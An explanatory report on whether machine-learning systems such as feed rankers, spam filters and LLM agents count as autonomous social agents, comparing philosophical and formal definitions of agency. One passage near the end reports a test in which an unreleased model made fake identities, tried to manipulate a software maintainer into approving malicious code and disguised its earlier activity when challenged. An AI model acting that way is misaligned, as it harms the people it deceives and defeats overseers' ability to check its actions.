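# Whether machine-learning algorithms act as autonomous social agents

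## The claim and the systems it concerns

Machine learning produces computer programs that learn their behaviour from data, whereas older methods require a programmer to specify it. These programs order social media posts, sort incoming mail, set prices in online shops and hold conversations. Some sociologists and philosophers think that these programs take part in social life as agents once people use them, and that they have effects their designers never intended. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society* (2023), the sociologist Massimo Airoldi calls them "social agents" whose power to act does not simply reflect their developers' intentions. Others answer that the programs are tools, or that any agency belongs to the firms and people around them.

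Much depends on the program in question. An argument that works for a chatbot may fail for a spam filter, and both differ from an ordinary computer program in a way that matters to the dispute.

### How a learning system gets its behaviour

Suppose an office wants to keep junk mail out of its inboxes. A programmer can write a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the sender is not in the address book and the subject line contains the word "prize". Anyone who reads the rule can tell why a message ended up where it did, and the rule will work the same way next year unless somebody edits it.

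Alternatively, the programmer collects a hundred thousand old messages that people have sorted into junk and ordinary mail, and runs a training procedure on them. The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers and guesses whether a message is junk. The procedure compares the guess with the human label and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many repetitions, the program can sort messages that no one has labelled. If the word "prize" counts against a message, that is because it appeared more often in the junk, not because anyone wrote a rule about it. The word may count for less when the message comes from a colleague, a combination that nobody in the office considered.

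A *learning system* is a program whose behaviour comes from data in this way, through a training procedure. Its *objective* is the quantity that training makes it increase or reduce; for the mail filter, this is the rate of wrong guesses. The *designer* is the people and firm that choose the objective, the data and the training. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the system to use, and need not be the designer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's system.

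In today's largest systems, the internal numbers are the strengths of connections between layers of simple processing nodes, which together form a neural network. In a network for images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though no one coded either. This makes a learning system hard to understand from its code alone. Twitter published the code of its feed in March 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Trained models ranked the tweets, so the code did not specify how to rank them. Twitter could not release the models, or the records of user behaviour behind them, without violating its users' privacy. Narayanan adds that two models with different algorithms but the same training data will generally behave more alike than two with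 the same algorithm and different data.

Designers can rarely measure what they care about, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* starts from the fact that a recommender cannot observe whether its viewers are satisfied and has to learn from something it can observe. On social media the usual proxy is engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Narayanan explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A platform may want advertising revenue, satisfied users or even a healthier public debate, but it can measure engagement with every post within seconds, while no one has a good way to connect the choice of what to show one person at one moment to those distant goals.

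Once in use, the system meets cases that were not in its training data. Meta's *Ranking and content* explains that Facebook's system gathers the posts a user could see and uses thousands of signals about each to predict which ones the user will find most interesting. The firm then retrains the system on what the user does. Unlike the original junk mail, which existed before there was any filter, clicks on a feed are responses to an order that the system itself produced. People look more at whatever is at the top, so a click on the first post partly reflects the user's interest and partly the post's position. Engineers try to separate the two, and Narayanan lists this among the field's persistent technical difficulties.

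### A feed with two posts

An invented example shows how human choices and learned predictions combine in a feed ranker, the program that decides the order of posts. The ranker is choosing between two posts for the top of someone's screen. From records of how similar people treated similar posts, it predicts a 10% chance that this person will like post A and a 2% chance that she will comment on it. For post B, the chances are 3% and 6%. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, which expresses how much that kind of response is worth, and adds up the results for each post.

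| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts as much as a like | Score if a comment counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 3% | 6% | 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 | 0.03 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.33 |

Post A ranks first with equal weights, but post B overtakes it once a comment counts for more than 1.75 likes, as it does with the heavier weight on comments. People chose the weights and decided to count likes and comments but not, for example, whether the reader felt better afterwards. The probabilities came from training. No one at the firm has looked at either post or formed a view about which one this reader should see.

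Now suppose the weight on comments stays at five and the system retrains on a month of new behaviour, in which people have begun to comment more on posts like A. The predicted chance of a comment on A rises from 2% to 5%, so its score becomes 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35. This is just above B's 0.33, so A returns to the top even though nobody at the firm has changed a weight.

Real rankers have the same basic structure. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) describes a user who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article, so the company needs a way to combine the predictions into one score. The combination is typically a weighted sum, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), though the full formula often has hundreds of further terms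 and adjustments. Platforms often want to find the weights that best keep people coming back over the long run, but there is no agreed method for doing so.

Over time, training has taken over some of the work that engineers did by hand. In 2010 Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank. Engineers set how much a photo counted relative to text, and they wrote another formula to estimate how much a user wanted to hear from a particular friend. Machine learning later replaced EdgeRank. According to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents and the company's own descriptions, by 2018 a trained model supplied the probabilities, while staff still set the weights for each type of interaction. X, formerly Twitter, has gone further. The code it released in January 2026 ranks everything by predicted engagement, without the hand-made features of earlier versions, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm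 source code drops* (2026).

Even there, the weights remain, and they can differ widely. The trade site Social Media Today reports a reading of X's source code in which a share by copied link is worth about 20 points, or 40 times a like, and a reply about 5. Staff also change the weights. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August 2026 that the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that provoked them, and had therefore given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost where the post came from a friend (quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). His remark is evidence both for and against the system's autonomy. Staff noticed a result that, on Bier's account, they did not want, which suggests that the system's behaviour was to some extent outside their control, but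 they then altered that behaviour by changing a weight.

### Language models and agents

A *large language model* (LLM) is a learning system that developers train to predict text, and which can then converse, reason in writing and produce code. Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, which gives it a broad grasp of language and the subjects it describes. They then refine it, and may do so by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, or, in mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that pass a check. The public usually uses a larger system that combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and web access. Refinement matters for any question about designers because it makes the finished product reflect a firm's decisions about which answers to reward,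 as well as the sources of the text it learned to predict.

An *LLM agent* is a large language model that uses tools such as a browser or email to carry out tasks in several steps. Asked to arrange a trip, it may search for trains, compare hotels, fill in a booking form and write to the host. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used LLM agents. To be included, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, and to change things on a computer as well as talk to its user. The second condition matters because an agent that meets it can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on what it has written.

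The industry's name for these products does not settle whether they are agents in the sense that sociologists and philosophers dispute. Staufer and colleagues similarly state that they use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes and do not mean to ascribe humanlike intentions or consciousness.

### Five systems to test the claim on

This report tests each notion in the dispute against the same five systems. The simplest is a thermostat in a flat. The tenant sets it to 20 degrees, and it turns the boiler on when the room falls below that temperature and off when the room rises above it. The thermostat doesn't learn, but some definitions of an agent are broad enough to include it. Anyone who adopts such a definition needs a further reason for thinking that learning systems are something new.

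The second is the trained version of the office's spam filter. It keeps learning as users move good messages out of the junk folder and report bad ones, and it acts on each message without their approval. Its objective is also close to what its users want.

The feed ranker is the program from the invented example, at the scale of a large platform. It deals mostly with people. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* treats such recommenders as software agents whose goals depend on whether the user clicks or buys, which makes the user's behaviour part of the program's environment. The ranker's objective can differ from the user's interest, and a third party, the advertiser, pays for the service.

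Another example is a price-setting program. An online kettle shop might rent one from a software firm, so that the designer and deployer are different companies. The program receives data on the shop's sales and its rivals' prices, tries out prices, and moves towards those that bring in more profit. The rivals may well run similar programs, in which case much of what it learns from is the behaviour of other software.

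The last of the five systems is an LLM agent that manages one person's email, calendar and purchases. Its user states a task in ordinary language without specifying the steps. It is the only one of the five that can explain itself in sentences, which makes it easy to credit with a mind but does not show that it has one.

### The claim in five premises

The statement that learning systems act as autonomous social agents, with effects nobody planned, runs several assertions together. Taken apart, they are these:

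1. Deployed learning systems act, and people do not merely use them.
2. They act with some independence from their designers.
3. Their acts take part in social life.
4. Some of the effects are ones that the designers did not intend.
5. It is right to attribute those effects to the system as well as to its makers.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who thinks of the feed ranker as a tool will reject the first, because the platform uses it to sell advertising much as a carpenter uses a saw, and talk of what either tool "does" is only a figure of speech. Johnson and Verdicchio deny the claim of independence directly, arguing that the people who design computational artefacts control how those artefacts behave. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) quote this view in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* and reply that it overlooks how learning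 systems respond to and interact with their surroundings, and that the lack of control goes beyond bugs and mistakes. The example of the two posts partly supports their reply. When A climbed back above B, the program was working exactly as designed, but its designers could not have predicted that this would happen. Still, the claim of "some independence" leaves open how much a system needs before it can fairly be called "autonomous".

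A system can operate independently without being social. Chan and colleagues observe that a factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and affect nothing except the product it is making. A feed ranker, by contrast, affects whose posts people see.

The easiest assertion to grant is that designers did not intend some of the effects, if an unintended effect is any result the designer did not aim for, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This proves very little about agency by itself, because medicines and new roads also have unintended effects, and few people consider a road an agent.

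The dispute is therefore mainly about what caused the result. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to blame either "the algorithm" or "users' natural behaviour" for what goes wrong on a platform, because in his view many of the effects come from the interaction of the two. If B tops the feed and an argument breaks out beneath it, there are at least three possible causes: the staff who decided that a comment counts as much as five likes, the users whose past comments produced the 6%, and the ranker that combined these for a reader neither group had in mind. A critic of the claim has to show that the staff and users account for the result, while a defender has to show that the ranker added something beyond what people fed into it. The example alone cannot settle which of them is right.

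Even if all five premises are true, they leave open the question of moral responsibility. Chan and colleagues accept that algorithmic systems can have agency in a narrow sense that does not involve consciousness, but insist that this shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the system. They compare the humans to employers, who can be legally liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. Airoldi defends the agency of learning systems but warns that stressing their autonomy could let developers and managers say they had no control over what a system did, making it harder to establish who should be held accountable.

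## What makes something an agent

Whether learning systems act, or people merely use them, depends on what acting requires. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, quotes a definition from a computer science textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Even a thermostat meets that definition. Philosophers have usually required more than computer scientists do. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium on the subject, Facal (2026) finds a tension between the two uses of the word.

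*Thin agency* is defined by what a system does and doesn't require a mind. *Thick agency* requires something more, such as intentions, understanding or goals of one's own. The rival definitions can be ordered only roughly from thick to thin. A bacterium, for example, meets one of the strictest definitions but not another.

### Acting for reasons

In the standard theory of action, which philosophers associate above all with Donald Davidson, what someone does is an action when her reasons cause it. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that a reason consists of a pro-attitude (a desire, or some other leaning in favour of a thing) and a belief. Together they make sense of the action and bring it about. For example, a shopkeeper might cut the price of a kettle because she wants to clear her shelves and believes that a lower price will do it.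 If she had the same desire and belief but cut the price only because head office ordered it, the desire would not explain what she did.

Striano reports in *Can artificial agents act?* that critics of the theory find it unclear what these mental states are and how they cause anything, and that some hold that people can also act spontaneously. For machines, the main difficulty is what counts as a belief. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) treats a belief as any state that represents how the world is, and a desire as one that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes. He concludes that there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with both. By these definitions, the feed ranker's probabilities are something like beliefs, and its weights are something like desires.

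Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, requires much more. A system's information has to be separate enough from its motives that the same information can combine with different motives. The information needs some internal structure, such as elements that stand for objects and their properties, and the system has to revise it when new evidence comes in. Even then, the beliefs may not be the system's own reasons. Dung proposes that they are if the system can reflect on them as reasons and then endorse or drop them, though he leaves open whether there is a less sophisticated way to qualify. The feed ranker does not reflect on reasons. An LLM agent can write a paragraph in which it weighs its reasons, but that paragraph may not describe what actually produced its behaviour. Davidson's formula therefore excludes machines only when combined with a demanding account of belief.

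### Goals of one's own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that an agent must be alive but need not have a mind. A living cell produces its own proteins, assembles them, and maintains the membrane and inner conditions that let this production continue. Jaeger calls such a system *autopoietic*, or self-manufacturing. Its basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep itself going. To do so, the cell must also behave in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards a richer supply of food. An algorithm gets its objective, data and computing environment from people. Because it can act only on somebody's behalf, Jaeger would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

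One objection is that employees also take their tasks from other people, and nobody denies that they act. Jaeger could answer that an employee has goals besides those in her contract and can resign, since he says that organisms can refuse to act as well as act.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave a more abstract definition in 2009. As Fourie states it, *minimal agency* has three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

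- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary does not depend on an observer.
- Normativity: the system has norms of viability, and its own conditions of existence set them.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its environment, and does so asymmetrically.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. The thermostat fails at least two. Whoever describes the system decides whether the boiler is part of it or part of its surroundings, and a cold room is bad for the tenant but not for the thermostat, which will last as long at 12 degrees as at 20. Learning doesn't change this. If the spam filter lets every junk message through, its users may replace it, but nothing in the filter works to prevent that. In 2025, Barandiaran and his colleague Almendros applied the conditions to large language models. Fourie reports that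 they concluded current models are not agents.

None of the three conditions mentions cells or metabolism, so an artefact could in principle satisfy them. Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

### Definitions by behaviour

In Daniel Dennett's account, an observer takes the *intentional stance* towards something by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, and predicting its behaviour on that basis. An intentional system, in the definition that List quotes, is anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. Dung gives the example of a chess program, whose moves are sometimes easier to understand if one supposes that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because supposing that it aims at correct sums adds nothing to what one could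 already predict.

Many people find this definition of agency too dependent on the observer. List therefore treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Dung likewise insists that the stance picks out objective patterns of behaviour.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) gives the best-known thin definition of an agent, which has three criteria. *Interactivity* is the ability to change state in response to a stimulus, *autonomy* is the ability to change state without a stimulus, and *adaptability* is the ability to change the rules by which one state leads to the next. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to take into account.

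Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013) illustrates this with examples observed through a video camera that runs for 30 seconds. Observed this way, a rock does not count as interactive, autonomous or adaptable, and a pendulum counts only as autonomous. A thermostat counts as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. Of the examples, only a human being, Alice, has all three properties. If the observer could see long-term effects, the rock would count as interactive because its erosion would be visible.

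Floridi uses Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, as an example of how much agency depends on the level of abstraction. Menace plays noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. The coloured beads in each box stand for the squares it can take. To make a move, the operator opens the right box and picks a bead at random. If Menace loses the game, she removes the beads it played. If the game is a draw, she doubles each of them, and if Menace wins, she replaces each with four. Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, so the chance of red is one half. If red comes up and Menace loses, the operator removes one red bead and the chance of red falls to a third. If blue comes up next time and Menace wins, the box then holds five blue beads and one red, and the chance of red falls to one in six. After enough games, Menace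 stops losing.

A spectator who sees only the moves will notice that Menace responds to its opponent, varies its play in the same position without prompting, and changes how it plays with experience. At this level it is an agent. But if the spectator looks inside the boxes, she finds one fixed rule for drawing beads and another for adding and removing them. Only the numbers of beads have changed, and those are part of the machine's state. Seen this way, Menace is no longer adaptable, so it is no longer an agent. The same holds for a neural network, whose training changes many internal numbers by a fixed procedure.

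Floridi answers the worry that this lets people say whatever they like by arguing that they have to fix a level before they can define a notion like agency at all, and that disputes become muddled when they leave the level unstated. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, instead uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also considers whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, a question designers need answered.

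Floridi (2023) later went further in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, arguing that systems such as ChatGPT do not think, reason or understand, but work statistically on the form of texts. They can still act successfully and learn to do better, so he concludes that people have separated successful action from the need for intelligence. A sea wave also affects the world, which is enough to make it an *actant* in the sociological approach called actor-network theory, but it cannot learn to act better. Floridi's examples of the systems' lack of intelligence, including trouble with simple mathematics, date from early 2023 and are a poor guide to current models. His claim about agency doesn't depend on them, because if action does not need intelligence, proof that a model is intelligent would not make it less of an agent.

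### Profiles instead of verdicts

Dung thinks that no single definition can do everything that philosophers and scientists want from the notion of agency. He therefore replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile of five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system tends towards in many situations and maintains when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: the system can function without deliberate intervention from outside, and at higher levels it relies more on learning than on what its designer built in.
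- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without anyone else having to carry it out.
- Planning: it can make decisions that depend on one another over time, because it has learned that one outcome helps to bring about another.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, in Dung's demanding sense.

When one system scores higher on planning and another scores higher on efficacy, it may make no sense to ask which is more of an agent. On this account, a language model that only returns text has no efficacy, however well it writes. Connecting the same model to a mailbox and a payment card raises its efficacy without changing the model.

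The first dimension also has levels. In what Dung calls goal-directed control, a system separately represents how likely its actions are to lead to various outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are, then picks the action with the highest expected value. In habitual control, the system has learned only which actions tend to work in which situations. The feed ranker is surprisingly close to goal-directed control because it keeps its predictions separate from its weights. If staff lower the weight on comments, the ranking changes at once. A price-setting program that had learned only which prices tend to be profitable would be under habitual control, and if the shop decided to clear its stock instead of making a profit, the program would have to learn again. Yet the ranker may plan very little, it has no reasons of its own in Dung's sense, and people choose its weights, so a simple yes or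 no about whether it is an agent would hide this mix of traits.

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton characterize agency by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They group these together because a system that has them all can pursue a goal over time, notice when an action has not had the expected result, and correct itself. A motion-sensitive light switch hardly counts as an agent. A sponge larva that swims towards the light and finds a place to settle on a reef has some claim to be one, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, though both have these capacities only to a low degree. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

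Other work from 2026 ties such distinctions to regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile systems by their autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity, and argue that different profiles call for different kinds of oversight. Fourie, who discusses their paper, classifies agency by type rather than degree. Agency in this typology is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation is conventionally a collective, legal, non-human agent. An AI system that could create rights and duties through its own acts would be an individual, legal, non-human agent. Fourie considers this controversial, but it would not require showing that the system was a moral agent.

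### The five systems compared

The table applies the yes-or-no definitions to the five test systems. The verdict on the thermostat viewed from outside comes from Floridi, and the verdict on language models comes from Barandiaran and Almendros. The other entries follow from the definitions, though they are open to some dispute.

| System | Standard theory | Jaeger; minimal agency | Dennett | Floridi and Sanders, from outside | Floridi and Sanders, with the code in view |
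|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Barely: "it wants 20 degrees" adds little | No: not autonomous | No |
| Spam filter | Only if a prediction can be a belief | No | To some extent | Yes, if it retrains unprompted | No: the learning procedure is fixed |
| Feed ranker | Only if a prediction can be a belief | No | Yes | Yes, if it retrains unprompted | No: the learning procedure is fixed |
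| Price-setting program | Only if a prediction can be a belief | No | Yes | Yes | No: the learning procedure is fixed |
| LLM agent | Disputed | No | Yes, more than the others | Yes, if it learns from earlier tasks | No: the learning procedure is fixed |

None of the five systems is an agent under Jaeger's definition or under minimal agency, and performing the same tasks better would not change that. For Dennett, agency is a matter of degree, because the more varied a system's behaviour is, the more useful it is to treat the system as having aims. Floridi and Sanders's criteria distinguish the learning systems from the thermostat, but only for an outside observer.

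Spam filters are a problem for the argument that machine-learning algorithms are autonomous social agents because they have thin agency. Judged from outside, a spam filter passes the same test as a feed ranker, yet hardly anyone thinks of a spam filter as a participant in social life. Something other than thin agency must therefore make the ranker more troubling, such as the difference between its objective and its users' interests.

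### The octopus's arm

Thin criteria for agency may be too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca tests Floridi and Sanders's criteria on an octopus's arm. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the arm itself determines where to bend, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. The arm meets all three criteria because it responds to what it touches, moves without instructions from the brain and adjusts its movements to the task, but it seems wrong to call it an agent.

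Figà-Talamanca imagines a severed octopus arm that makes exactly the movement with which a living octopus brings food to its mouth. The movement is fetching in the living animal, but nothing about the severed arm alone determines whether it is fetching, inspecting or merely twitching. He concludes that an agent needs *functional unity*, meaning that the same system both generates goals and pursues them, whereas the arm only pursues them. He argues that AI systems are like the arm, because what they do counts as driving or recommending only in relation to the people they do it for. He proposes calling them "responsive and contested scaffolds", meaning parts of our surroundings that help us to do things, adjust their own behaviour, and can make it hard to say whose action the result is.

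Floridi and Sanders could accept that the arm is an agent. Their approach already admits animals and organisations, and Chai and Railton see no difficulty in a group agent whose members are also agents. Figà-Talamanca answers that a concept stretched this far loses its meaning, and that a new kind of thing deserves a new word. He also considers sailors, whose separate jobs make full sense only as part of navigating a ship. If dependence on a larger whole ruled out agency, the sailors would not be agents either. He replies that we can describe each sailor's steering or calculating as intentional even in isolation, which we cannot do with a compass. This seems right about the compass but is less convincing about an LLM agent, whose search for a cheaper train looks purposeful even to someone who knows nothing about its user.

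The feed ranker is hard to square with Figà-Talamanca's view that a recommender's behaviour fulfils something the consumer started. A person who opens an app to see a friend's photographs did not set out to produce as many comments as possible. The platform chose that aim. If the ranker is part of a larger agent, as an arm is part of an octopus, then that agent includes the company that runs the platform.

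### Firms as agents

We say that a company raised its prices or broke a contract, and the law allows it to own property and sue in its own name. But a company is not an organism, and it has no mind apart from those of its members. The thick definitions may therefore exclude something we ordinarily treat as an agent.

Manuel Velasquez, in Fourie's account of the debate, argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He holds that intentions need a conscious mind, which only individuals have, so a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Peter French argued the opposite in 1979. In his view, a corporation's chart of positions and its rules for making decisions form an internal decision structure, which combines what many people intend and do into a decision of the corporation itself. List defines an agent by function, as something that has representations of how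 things are and of how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Suitably organised firms, courts and states have all of this, and he thinks we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise.

List's defence of firms as agents makes it harder to deny that machines can be agents. If a sales forecast can serve as a firm's belief and a profit target as its desire, then lacking a conscious mind no longer disqualifies the price-setting program, which also has a forecast and a target. French's argument avoids this result more easily, because human intentions go into every corporate decision and there are no people inside the software. Jaeger could consistently say that a firm, like an algorithm, acts on behalf of living agents, although this departs from the way most people talk.

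It is unclear how much ordinary talk about agency should count. The law can make a company a legal agent without any theory of its psychology, and whether the company deserves moral blame is a separate question.

### Words and facts

Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". Floridi would call the spam filter an agent, Jaeger an algorithm and Figà-Talamanca a scaffold. But they could agree on every detail of how it works, including that people gave it its objective, that it understands nothing and that it changes with experience. They would then have no reason to disagree about which messages it will send to the junk folder.

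In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) regard agency as a status that emerges from social interaction, not a property located in a system. They point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network.

Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used. Whether a system keeps the value of an outcome separate from its learned habits is a fact about how it works, and one can investigate it by changing the value and watching whether the behaviour changes before any retraining. Some formal tests for agents also depend on how a system would respond to a change. Whether an LLM agent has beliefs in Dung's sense is also a factual question, but a harder one. Whether it could act for reasons without being conscious may not be purely factual, and Dung describes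 it as an open question, both empirical and metaphysical.

In 2023 Jaeger wrote that an LLM's autonomy is inflexible and predetermined from outside, and predicted that no LLM would ever set its own goals. Chai and Railton agree that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems, but they consider it increasingly out of date to say that algorithms yield only what people build or feed into them. Fourie cites stronger evidence, an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie reads this as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which nobody programmed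 but which help a system reach the goal it was given. "Inflexible" describes such behaviour poorly, but people had set the goal it served, so the episode does not refute Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's final goals come from outside.

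## Tools, agents and kinds of autonomy

Calling a learning system a tool usually implies that it does only what someone set it up to do. Several computer scientists have tried to make the difference between a tool and an agent testable. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can meet. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

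### Changing what actions do

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it steps left, the chance is 0.3. If an experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, the chance of getting the cheese by stepping right falls to 0.3. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials will step left in order to end up on the right.

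The full definition uses variables and mechanisms. The mouse's step, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are all variables. A variable's mechanism is the way its value depends on its causes, so the mechanism behind the step is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and watches which others change in response. One variable is an agent's decision, and a later one is its utility (something the agent values for its own sake), if three conditions hold:

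1. The policy behind the decision changes when the mechanism of the later variable changes.
2. It still changes when the later variable no longer affects anything else. The mouse's position fails this condition, because once position has no bearing on the cheese, the mouse ignores the ice. Its position was only a means.
3. It stops changing when the decision no longer affects anything. This shows that the system was responding to the consequences of what it did.

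Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents learn of each change and always choose the best policy available. Such experiments are easy to run in a simulation, but a platform cannot easily change how millions of people react to a post, so for a real feed the test is mostly a thought experiment.

### Model, training process or firm

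The thermostat's policy is to turn the boiler on below 20 degrees and off above 20. If someone replaces the boiler with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will turn the machine on in a cold room and leave it on as the room gets colder. Its policy has not changed, so it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a thermostat that turned it on in a warm room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

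The same test applies to the feed ranker. In the example with two posts, a comment counted five times as much as a like, and post B came first because it had a 6% chance of a comment against 2% for post A. Suppose readers' habits change and these two chances are swapped. A frozen copy of the ranker, whose internal numbers no longer change, will keep predicting the old rates and putting B first, so it fails the test, like the thermostat. If the ranker retrains on the new behaviour, A's score rises to 0.10 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.40, B's falls to 0.03 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.13, and A moves to the top. Together, the ranker and its training procedure have changed their policy after readers began to respond differently.

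This looks like agency, but whether the ranker meets the third condition depends on how it learns. If readers saw the posts in random order whatever the ranker did, a ranker that learns to predict comments and sorts by its predictions would still move A to the top, even though its order no longer affected anyone. It tracks readers' habits rather than responding to the consequences of its own choices. A ranker that learns by trying different orders and keeping those that get more comments would meet the condition, because an order that nobody sees gets no extra comments.

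The firm passes this test more easily. Its staff chose to sort by predicted response because of how this affects readers, and they would presumably stop if the order made no difference. The firm also responds to changes that retraining cannot pick up. If advertisers started paying for minutes watched and stopped caring about comments, the ranker would keep favouring comments until somebody changed the weights, as X's staff did with the weight on replies. So with respect to revenue, the firm is the agent and the ranker is one of the means it uses.

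An LLM agent is harder to classify because people can tell it in words that something has changed. If a booking site swaps two buttons and displays a notice about it, the agent can read the notice and press the other button without any retraining. One could say that the agent has changed its policy, or that its policy was always to press whichever button the page describes as the right one. As with Menace's matchboxes, whether the policy has changed depends on what the observer treats as part of the rule.

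Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on what the analyst includes in the model. If she leaves out a decision, the procedure will label the variables it directly affects as decisions. If she leaves out a goal, the procedure will label the variables that lead to it as goals. Someone who draws a diagram of a platform without its staff may therefore conclude that the software makes the decisions, and someone who omits revenue may conclude that the platform values engagement for its own sake. The procedure also cannot separate agents that share a goal. In a game where a robot helps a human get what they want, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would likewise treat a firm and a ranker that pursued exactly what the firm wanted as one agent.

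This limits the test's usefulness to both sides. Critics cannot rule out an agent by pointing to the frozen model, and defenders who include the training process or the staff have not shown that the software alone is an agent.

### Predicting what a system will do

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a rival test that requires only a record of behaviour. Following Dennett, they compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them by Bayes' rule:

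P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *D* is its probability under the device description, averaged over all the rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times as probable under the device description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was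 still classified as an agent, so a system can pass the test without being perfectly competent.

A thermostat's mechanical description, "start heating if the temperature is too low", is about as simple as its goal-based description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating it as a borderline case. They contrast it with the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network only reacts to the board position, but describing it mechanically would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win" is short.

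The same reasoning favours treating a frozen feed ranker as an agent, even though it fails the test in *Discovering Agents*. An outsider will predict the ranker's choices better by supposing that it aims to attract comments than by trying to write out its rule.

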